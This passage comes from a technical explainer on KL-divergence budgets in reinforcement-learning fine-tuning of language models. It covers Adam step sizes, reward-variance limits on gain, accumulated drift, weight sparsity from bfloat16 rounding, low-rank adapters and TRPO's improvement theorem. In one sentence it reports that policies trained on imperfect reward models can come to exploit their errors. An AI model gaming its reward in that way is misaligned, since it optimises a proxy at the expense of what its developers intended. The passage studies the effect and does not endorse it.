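where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size and stays there, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both shrink to a thousandth, and the update ends up as large as before.

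For tokens A and B, a steady gradient of ±0.25 with a learning rate of 0.14 moves the logits by ±0.14, which produces a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. A steady gradient of ±0.00025 moves the logits just as far and produces the same KL. With a plain gradient step, the smaller gradient would have produced a KL a million times smaller.

An update uses some of the KL budget even when the gradient is pure noise. Adam's usual settings average the gradient over about 10 steps ($m$) and its square over about 1,000 ($v$). With these settings, noise alone moves a parameter by roughly $0.23\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A gradient much larger than all the recent ones moves it by up to about $3.2\eta$ on the step it arrives, because $v$ changes more slowly than $m$.

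The limit on the learning rate therefore has to be calculated from the direction Adam actually takes. If $d$ is the vector of values $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, the limit is $\sqrt{2\delta/d^\top Fd}$. Melo and colleagues likewise use Adam's proposed step for $\Delta$, instead of the gradient, when they predict the KL of an update.

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the latest gradient with Adam's momentum, which is a running average of gradients. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, so the two pointed almost the same way. In reinforcement learning with a checker, it was −0.007, so they were nearly orthogonal. Much of the KL in each Adam step therefore comes from movement in directions that the latest batch does not support.

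They also found that the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that dividing by $\sqrt v$ mostly makes all the updates larger and does less to favour some parameters over others. Plain gradient steps at a much higher learning rate worked about as well as AdamW. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six benchmarks with plain steps and 69.5% with AdamW. The paper did not compare KL divergences, but plain steps do have the advantage of shrinking when the gradients do.

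### Reward variance limits the gain

Even the best step can't gain much if all the responses score about the same. Let $s(y)=\Delta^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ be the first-order change in the log probability of response $y$, which has a variance of $\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The predicted gain $g^\top\Delta$ is the average of $R(y)\,s(y)$, which is the covariance of the reward and this change. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

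$$g^\top\Delta\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top F\Delta}\le\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A policy with a separate logit for every response reaches this bound. A real network usually falls short of it because its parameters can't adjust each response's probability independently. The quantity $g^\top F^{-1}g$ is the part of the reward variance that a linear combination of the log-probability gradients can account for.

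With many prompts, the variance in the bound is the reward variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If a model always solves half the problems in its training set and never solves the other half, rewards vary a lot across the set but not among responses to the same prompt, so $g$ is zero and no step has a predicted gain.

When a checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the reward variance at a pass rate of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. At a pass rate of 0.5 the variance is 0.25, so a budget of 0.01 nats per response allows a predicted gain of $\sqrt{2\times0.01\times0.25}\approx0.07$ in one step, which would raise the pass rate to about 0.57.

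The table compares this prediction with the highest pass rate any policy can reach when $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is exactly 0.01 nats. The best policy multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another, so the calculation is the same as for a coin whose chance of heads is the pass rate.

| Pass rate before | Reward variance | Predicted pass rate | Highest possible pass rate |
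|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 100.4% | 99.8% |

The variance bound applies only to the linear prediction, so the actual gain can be larger, as it is at low pass rates. At a 99% pass rate, the linear prediction is impossible because it exceeds 100%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit that always holds. A policy within $\delta$ nats of the current one can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is about 0.07 for 0.01 nats.

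If the budget is 0.01 nats per token instead of per response, a 500-token response can use about 5 nats. Both limits on the gain are then above 1, so neither rules out any possible gain.

The square-root relationship also appears in results for large changes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the gain in expected reward by a multiple of $\sqrt{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ when extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance about $\sigma^2$. If extreme rewards are more common, the bound can include a further term proportional to the KL itself.

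*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible gain for a policy that can take any form is exactly $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, where $\lambda$ is again the extra reward per additional nat of budget. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ under the original policy, this gain equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for a divergence of any size. For a small step, both divergences are close to $\delta$, so the gain is about $2\lambda\delta$, as derived above.

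### Accurate rewards can still teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but that spread limits how fast training can raise the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that plain gradient training needs time at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(R)^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the average within-prompt variance at the start. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger, however accurate the reward model is.

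Experiments then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair as the stand-in did but with smaller gaps between scores, giving it a reward variance of 0.11. Five others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the initial policy's response pairs correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Across the runs, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the training reward after one epoch was 0.98.

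The less accurate models had their greatest advantage early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under these models and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

The theorem assumes that the learning rate stays fixed and small. A step scaled to a KL budget would remove part of the problem. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 shortens $g$ by the same factor but leaves $\Delta^*$ unchanged, because the step formula divides by the length of the gradient. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, the predicted rise in the true reward $R^*$ is

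$$\rho\,\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R^*)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards within prompts. The variance of the reward model's scores drops out. Razin and colleagues agree that natural gradients would in theory fix slow learning of this kind, but they consider them impractical for language models because of the size of the matrix to invert.

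### How much of a total budget is left

Now suppose the budget is a total of $B$ nats, measured from the base model, and $F$ stays constant throughout training. The permitted policies then form a ball of radius $\sqrt{2B}$ in Fisher length around the base model. The first step starts at the centre, so it can use the entire budget in any direction.

After training has used $k$ nats, the policy is $\sqrt{2k}$ from the centre. A further step is sure to stay inside the ball, whatever its direction, if its Fisher length is at most

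$$\sqrt{2B}-\sqrt{2k}.$$

The KL of that step, measured from the current policy, is $(\sqrt B-\sqrt k)^2$. With $B=1$ and $k=0.64$, it is $(1-0.8)^2=0.04$ nats.

How large a step fits within the budget depends on its direction. Subtracting the divergence already used from the budget leaves 0.36 nats, but that is the correct limit only for a step at right angles to the change so far. A step of 0.36 nats directly away from the base model would bring the total to $(0.8+0.6)^2=1.96$ nats, almost twice the budget. A step directly back towards the base model can be as large as 3.24 nats before it leaves the ball on the far side.

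If $c$ is the total change since the base model, the new total is

$$k+\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta+c^\top F\Delta.$$

Computing the last term takes one product with $F$ and shows how far the update can move in the proposed direction within the budget. The 0.04-nat rule is the worst case over all directions.

The rule can fail for real policies because their $F$ isn't constant. For example, a coin that starts out fair has a total divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$, of 0.64 nats when its probability of heads reaches 92.5%. A further step of 0.04 nats, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$, can raise that probability to 97.8% and the total to 1.22 nats. Staying within a total budget therefore requires measuring the divergence from the base model directly during training.

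### How steps add up

The same geometry explains why the KL divergences of single updates do not determine the total. If $F$ is constant, $n$ steps of $\delta$ nats each in the same direction have a combined Fisher length of $n\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the total KL is $n^2\delta$. If the steps are instead orthogonal to one another under $F$, the total is $n\delta$.

A hundred steps of 0.0001 nats each add up to about 0.01 nats if their directions are unrelated and about 1 nat if they all go in the same direction. Steps of this size use up a total budget of 1 nat after 100 updates in the same direction or 10,000 in unrelated directions.

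Training falls in between, and even a little agreement between steps matters. Suppose that 1% of each step's KL comes from a drift that all the steps share, and the other 99% comes from unrelated noise. After 100 steps, the drift and the noise have each contributed about 0.01 nats. After 1,000 steps, the noise has contributed about 0.1 nats and the drift about 1 nat.

A related result does not require $F$ to be constant. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that share a conversation and are updated one at a time. It shows that updates with budgets $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ can shift the distribution of contexts the team encounters by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\delta_1}+\sqrt{\delta_2}+\cdots$, so ten updates with budgets of 0.01 nats each have the same bound as one update with a budget of 1 nat.

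They also show that using old samples makes this worse. If all $n$ models train on conversations collected before the first update, the penalty subtracted from the guaranteed improvement grows like $n^2\sqrt\delta$. Collecting new conversations after each update reduces the penalty to order $n\sqrt\delta$.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how far the steps of a real run agree. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, they recorded models' weights at successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning with a checker, along with the log probabilities that each checkpoint gave to a fixed set of the base model's responses. In their main run, a straight line over time explained more than 70% of the variation in most weights, and typically about 80% of the variation in a token's log probability. The pattern held across 13 settings, including one with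 plain gradient steps instead of AdamW.

A straight line explains about 44% of the variation in an average random walk, so a good linear fit does not prove steady drift. The extrapolation tests are stronger evidence, because one would not expect extending a random walk to improve accuracy. The researchers drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it without further training. Accuracy on competition mathematics kept improving until the line reached the equivalent of about step 900, then declined.

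Their explanation is that the noise in individual updates largely cancels, while the patterns common to many successful responses keep pushing the weights in the same direction. This fits the near-zero similarity that Mukherjee and colleagues found between new gradients and momentum, since a drift can be a tiny part of each step and still dominate after hundreds of steps. If log probabilities move in a straight line, the KL divergence from the base model grows with the square of the number of steps while the quadratic approximation holds.

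## Does a KL budget also keep the weights close to where they were?

A KL budget limits how far the policy's output probabilities move. Whether it also limits how far the weights move depends on the curvature of the KL divergence. Let $\mu$ be the smallest value of $v^\top Fv$ among all the unit-length directions $v$ in which an update could go. Then $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is at least $\mu\|\Delta\|^2$. For a small update with a KL divergence of $K$ nats, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is also about $2K$, so

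$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the ordinary length of the change in the weights.

In the earlier example with a copper and a silver coin, the curvature was 0.25 for the copper coin's parameter and 25 for the silver coin's. A budget of 0.01 nats therefore limits the parameter change to a length of 0.28. If only the silver coin's parameter can move, $\mu$ rises to 25 and the limit falls to 0.028.

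The bound is useless if $\mu$ is tiny. With $\mu=10^{-8}$, the same budget allows a change of length 1,414, and with $\mu=0$ there is no limit.

### Directions that cost almost no KL

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have many directions with zero curvature. Each attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, contains a value matrix and an output matrix, and only their product affects the result. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. For example, multiplying every value weight by 10 and dividing every output weight by 10 moves the weights a long way, but the KL divergence is zero. For a head of width 128 with its own value matrix, the invertible matrix has 16,384 entries, and each gives a direction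 with zero curvature.

The query and key matrices, which determine the tokens a head attends to, have a similar symmetry. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding token positions restrict this symmetry.

Many other directions are nearly flat. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) starts from networks without nonlinearities, where such symmetries are exact and $F$ is zero along them for any weights. Adding ReLU, a common nonlinearity, gives most of these directions a small curvature and leaves some exactly flat.

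They tested this on an image classifier with 410,880 weights, using the Hessian of its training loss, a close relative of $F$. For a simplified version of the network, with the nonlinearities removed and the inputs rescaled, the theory predicts only 900 directions with substantial curvature. The real network's 5,000 most curved directions covered about 95% of that 900-dimensional space, so the remaining 400,000 or so lay almost entirely in the space that is flat in the simplified network. The classifier was small, but the result shows how few directions a KL budget might constrain.

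An update doesn't have to move in the flat directions, though. The covariance bound on the gain from a step also limits the policy gradient's component along any unit direction $v$:

$$|g^\top v|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)\,v^\top Fv}.$$

If the reward variance is 0.25, the gradient's component along a direction with curvature $10^{-8}$ is at most 0.00005. Plain gradient steps therefore mostly don't move the weights in directions where a large change would barely increase the KL divergence.

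Adam can remove this protection because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, currently 3 and 1. The gradient is proportional to (1, 3), which is orthogonal to the flat direction (3, −1). Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), so a fifth of the step's squared length lies along the flat direction.

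The natural gradient has the opposite problem, since dividing by a tiny curvature can magnify sampling noise. TRPO programs often add 0.1 times the identity matrix to $F$, which keeps the curvature at 0.1 or more in every direction. If the program also uses this modified matrix to set the step length, a budget of 0.01 nats limits the step to a length of 0.45.

Training methods can differ greatly in how far they move the weights. Evolution strategies try random changes to all the weights and combine them according to the rewards they earn. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared them with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. After 79 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights 5,200 times as far in a Qwen model and 2,900 times as far in a Llama model. Such movement can also change the model's outputs. *Evolutionary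 Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found drift several orders of magnitude larger than under GRPO, and the KL divergence from the base model rose as training continued.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left most weights effectively unchanged across seven training algorithms and ten models. In some cases, only 5% of the weights changed. With one algorithm, PRIME, about 70% of the weights appeared untouched throughout training.

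*The Path Not Taken*, published in November 2025, repeated the comparison with a stricter test, in which a weight counted as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. A fixed tolerance can miss changes to small weights and count meaningless differences in large ones, because models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose spacing between values depends on the size of the number.

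Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged in 12 models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses, left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged in three models. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from two long runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Five runs started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Among the weights in one block that changed in at least one of two runs, on average 55% to 60% changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

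The researchers then compared the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reinforcement learning left these values almost identical and barely rotated the directions with the largest values. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Reinforcement learning also changed fewer "principal weights" than expected by chance. These are the largest entries in a simplified version of the matrix built from its strongest directions. The researchers use them as a proxy for high curvature, which takes too much computation to measure directly in large reasoning models.

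### What the KL argument explains

*The Path Not Taken* attributes these patterns to three "gates": a KL limit on each step, the geometry of the pretrained model, and numerical rounding. The first gate assumes that an update fits the policy to an ideal target. The target multiplies each response's probability under a reference policy by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of a KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The theorem states that, for a small enough update,

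$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})\lesssim\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{old}).$$

This is a weak limit if the target is far away. Suppose the old policy is also the reference, half its responses are correct, correct answers earn a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The target then almost always answers correctly, and its divergence from the old policy is 0.69 nats. If only 1% of responses are correct, the divergence is 4.6 nats. The theorem is proved only for divergences approaching zero, so it doesn't guarantee a small update in either case. Real training takes a few gradient steps instead of fitting the target fully. Without a KL penalty, the target doesn't exist and the paper relies on clipping to limit the KL. Whether clipping does this is a separate question.

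The second gate uses the bound $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$ and assumes that $\mu$ is positive in the directions the update can take. The paper doesn't estimate $\mu$, so we can't calculate a distance from the bound. It also doesn't explain why updates would tend to follow low-curvature directions. A KL budget allows longer steps in those directions but doesn't cause the policy to move along them, and the policy gradient's component along them is small.

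The stable singular values don't show whether the update's direction matters, either. Changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ can't change any singular value by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, so any small enough update leaves them nearly unchanged, whatever its direction. One of the comparisons matched the two training methods on mathematics performance, but testing the effect of direction would require matching them on how far the weights moved.

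In the most direct test of the model's geometry, researchers altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. In one layer, they rotated the value matrices and rotated the output matrix to match, so the model computed exactly the same function. In the other, they also shuffled the attention heads. They then compared which weight positions changed during training with those that changed in an unaltered run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in all the others.

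This is good evidence that the pattern depends on how individual weights encode the pretrained model's function. It does not show that the KL limit or low curvature causes the pattern. The rotated model has the same output probabilities, so a given change in policy has the same KL divergence as before. The rotation also keeps the curvatures the same, though it turns their directions. It does change the individual weights, because each new weight is a mixture of old ones. Adam's rescaling and bfloat16 rounding both act on individual weights, so either could contribute to the pattern.

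Another experiment restricted training to selected weights. After 320 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training all the weights gave an average score of 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. Training only the principal weights, which were half of the total, gave 53.8%, and training only the other half gave 55.4%. Training only the smallest weights, about 59% of the total, gave 56.7%. This supports the claim that principal weights are less useful for reinforcement learning, though the differences are only a few points.

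### How rounding hides small updates

A typical language-model weight is around 0.01 in size, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, an Adam step usually moves a weight by no more than about a twentieth of that gap. Most training programs therefore keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format, where small updates can accumulate. They round this copy to bfloat16 whenever they run the model.

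Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights didn't change. They found this in five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A lack of gradient therefore doesn't explain why most weights stay the same.

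Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies of the weights during GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On average, an update changed 99.5% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 weights. When the same updates were rounded to FP16, which has finer spacing than bfloat16, 2.4% of the weights changed. In FP8, which is coarser, 0.07% changed. In models with up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights also stayed the same per update.

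These figures cover single updates, so they are higher than the 36% to 92% in *The Path Not Taken*, which compared models before and after whole training runs. A weight of 0.01 that moves by $3\times10^{-6}$ in the same direction at every step reaches the next bfloat16 value after about 20 steps. If the model generates its responses in bfloat16, only the visible changes contribute to the KL divergence between one batch and the next. The hidden ones can still affect the policy later.

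Rounding could also explain part of the overlap between runs. Small weights need smaller changes to reach a new bfloat16 value, and runs from the same base model start with the same small weights. Rotating a layer mixes large and small weights, which would remove this shared pattern. *The Path Not Taken* found that changed weights were small more often than expected by chance, and that raising the learning rate made most of the apparent sparsity disappear. But it argues that rounding only makes visible an underlying bias in which weights change. The changes cluster in particular rows and columns, which weight size alone may not explain.

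Sparsity of this kind also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a study of ordinary fine-tuning in which 77% to 98% of the weights of small language models, stored in bfloat16, never changed.

### The learning rate as a partial explanation

Later studies confirm that reinforcement learning, as developers usually run it, changes a model's weights less than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that the weight change had an average length of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found sparser updates with reinforcement learning, although more weights changed as training continued. In robot-control models, *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026)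 found that PPO changed 15% of parameters, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning without a trust region.

*Sparsity Curse* found that the updates from two reinforcement learning runs were nearly orthogonal. This is compatible with the overlap in *The Path Not Taken*, because two runs can change many of the same weights by unrelated amounts.

Most of these comparisons are confounded because the two kinds of training also tend to use different learning rates. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates used to train the models in the original study of sparse updates. The median was $5\times10^{-6}$ for supervised fine-tuning, ten times the median of $5\times10^{-7}$ for reinforcement learning and preference training.

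They then trained small models to imitate larger ones, using responses written by either the small model or the larger one. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 85% to 90% of weights moved by less than $10^{-6}$ over the whole run. At $5\times10^{-5}$, only 52% to 60% did. Training on the small model's own responses never produced sparser updates than training on the larger model's responses under the same settings. The fivefold increase in the learning rate lowered the share of weights that barely moved by 25 to 38 percentage points. Most of the gaps between the two kinds of training in *The Path Not Taken* are larger, so the learning rate may explain only part of them. The experiment also used no rewards, so it doesn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning itself.

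The learning rate also limits how far the weights can move, and this limit doesn't depend on $\mu$. If Adam moves each of 7 billion weights by at most $10^{-6}$, the whole step is at most 0.084 long. A hundred such steps can't move the weights farther than 8.4, even if they all go in the same direction. Adam sometimes moves a weight by more than the learning rate, but its usual settings cap by how much.

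KL may still affect the weights indirectly, because developers choose learning rates that keep training stable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO experiments, rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$ destabilised training. If developers keep the learning rate low to avoid large policy changes, the weights could also stay close to their starting values, even where the KL bound on the weights is useless.

### Do low-rank adapters limit drift?

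Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the addition can use. The rank doesn't limit the addition's size, since multiplying $B$ by 10 makes the addition ten times as large without raising its rank. The adapter also has flat directions, because multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged.

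Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived a bound on KL divergence that grows with the rank. They analysed a single layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ sigmoid outputs, trained on a yes-or-no classification task with plain gradient steps. The bound has the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{initial})\lesssim Me^M,\qquad M=C\big(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k\big)^2,$$

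where $C$ depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the input size and a limit on the gradients. The proof assumes random inputs and random initial values for $A$ and $B$, and ignores terms of second order in the learning rate. The researchers present the result as a qualitative guide.

In a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases $M$ by only 43%. When $M$ is small, the bound rises by little more than that. The bound would rise tenfold only if it were already about 400 nats at rank 4, which is far too high to be informative.

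The effect was much stronger in their experiments. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 300 steps. KL divergence from the initial model rose with rank in all three families and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 or more than at ranks of 16 or less. Accuracy was similar with and without a KL penalty.

The Gemma experiments also compared rank-16 adapters with training all the weights. The KL was about ten times lower with the adapters than with full training, while adding a KL penalty reduced it only modestly under either method. Without the penalty, the reward fell to zero in full training but stayed just below 4 with the adapters. The runs were short and used a single random seed. Every rank also used the same learning rate, which may suit some ranks better than others, so the experiments can't separate the effect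 of rank from that of the learning rate.

Low rank doesn't guarantee stability either. *The Path Not Taken* tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the adapter in the strongest directions of the original matrix. It performed no better than standard LoRA at the same ranks, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier.

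## What does TRPO guarantee, and how does it enforce the budget?

The policy gradient does not determine how large each update should be. Schulman (2016), in *Optimizing Expectations*, points out that it is hard to find one step size that works for a whole training run, because the statistics of the states and rewards change. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits each update by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The cap is based on a theorem that guarantees improvement, but the practical algorithm departs from the theorem and loses most of the guarantee.

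TRPO was designed with simulated robots and video games in mind. The policy picks an action based on the current state, and the action brings a reward and leads to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the weights add up to 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps. The objective $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of the rewards. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much more the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ by taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ immediately.

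### The performance-difference identity and the surrogate

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity for the difference in reward between any two policies:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s\rho_{\text{new}}(s)\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the expected number of visits the new policy makes to state $s$, with later visits discounted.

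To prove it, let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under the old policy. The advantage of an action is the average of $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. We sum these terms along a path generated by the new policy, discounting each by $\gamma^t$. Every $V$ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave the path's total discounted reward minus $V(s_0)$. Averaged over paths, this is $J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

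The identity is exact however far apart the policies are. But using it to choose a new policy would require knowing which states each candidate would visit, and the batch only contains states that the old policy visited. The surrogate objective therefore keeps the old visits:

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

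To estimate the sum over actions from old samples, multiply the advantage of each sampled action by its probability ratio, $\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$.

The surrogate has the same value and slope as the true reward at the old policy, but it becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. Suppose an agent has to answer a yes-or-no question, and gets a second question if its answer is wrong. A correct answer earns 1 point and ends the episode. With a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and no discounting, the agent expects 0.75 points. If that chance rises to $q$ on both questions, the true reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ and the surrogate is $q+0.25$. At $q=0.6$ these are 0.84 and 0.85. At $q=0.9$ they are 0.99 and 1.15, although the maximum possible reward is 1. The surrogate is too high because it uses the old policy's 50% chance of reaching the second question,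 while the new policy has only a 10% chance of reaching it.

The gap in this example is $(q-0.5)^2$, so it grows with the square of the change in policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true reward, but it is hard to determine how small the step must be.

### Mixing in a better policy

Kakade and Langford's answer was conservative policy iteration. The obvious alternative is to switch entirely to a policy $\pi'$ that picks the action with the highest estimated value in every state. With exact values, that never makes the policy worse. With a learned estimate, as *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes, errors often mislead such greedy updates. Conservative policy iteration instead follows $\pi'$ only a fraction $\alpha$ of the time:

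$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

In a slightly simplified form, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage of $\pi'$ in any state, ignoring its sign. The surrogate's gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so if $\pi'$ has a positive advantage on average over the states the old policy visits, a small enough $\alpha$ always improves the policy.

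Kakade and Langford also worked out a safe value for $\alpha$. They multiply the discounted total by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward, between 0 and a maximum $R$. If $\mathbb A$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ on this scale, setting $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb A/4R$ raises this scaled total by at least $\mathbb A^2/8R$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb A=0.1$, the agent follows $\pi'$ in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

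Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because each update adds another network that the agent has to store and sometimes run. TRPO needed a guarantee for an ordinary update to one network's parameters.

### The monotonic-improvement theorem

The theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* covers any pair of policies:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

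Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

The proof measures the change in policy by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the actions' probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation in any state. The old and new policies can then share random numbers so that, in any given state, they pick different actions with probability at most $\alpha$. The probability that they have picked different actions at least once in the first $t$ steps is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, and otherwise they are still in the same state.

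The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state, so the new policy's average advantage over the old one is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in absolute value. Replacing the new policy's states with the old policy's therefore changes the contribution of step $t$ by at most $4\alpha\epsilon\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. Summing these changes over all steps, with discounting, gives a total error of at most $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound contains $\alpha^2$ because an error requires the policies to disagree twice, once before step $t$, which can lead them to different states, and again at step $t$, which can make the new policy's average advantage nonzero.

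The last step uses the bound that $\alpha^2$ is at most the maximum KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality is tighter by a factor of two, so $C$ could be half as large. Total variation doesn't depend on the order of the two policies, so the theorem also holds with the KL divergence reversed, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

It follows that maximising the lower bound can't reduce the reward. Call the right-hand side of the theorem $M(\pi_{\text{new}})$. At the old policy the divergence is zero and the surrogate is exact, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. If $\pi_{\text{new}}$ maximises $M$, then

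$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge M(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge M(\pi_{\text{old}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The first inequality is the theorem, and the second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates. Repeating the update gives a sequence of policies whose reward never falls. Statisticians call this scheme minorisation-maximisation.

### How small the guaranteed step is

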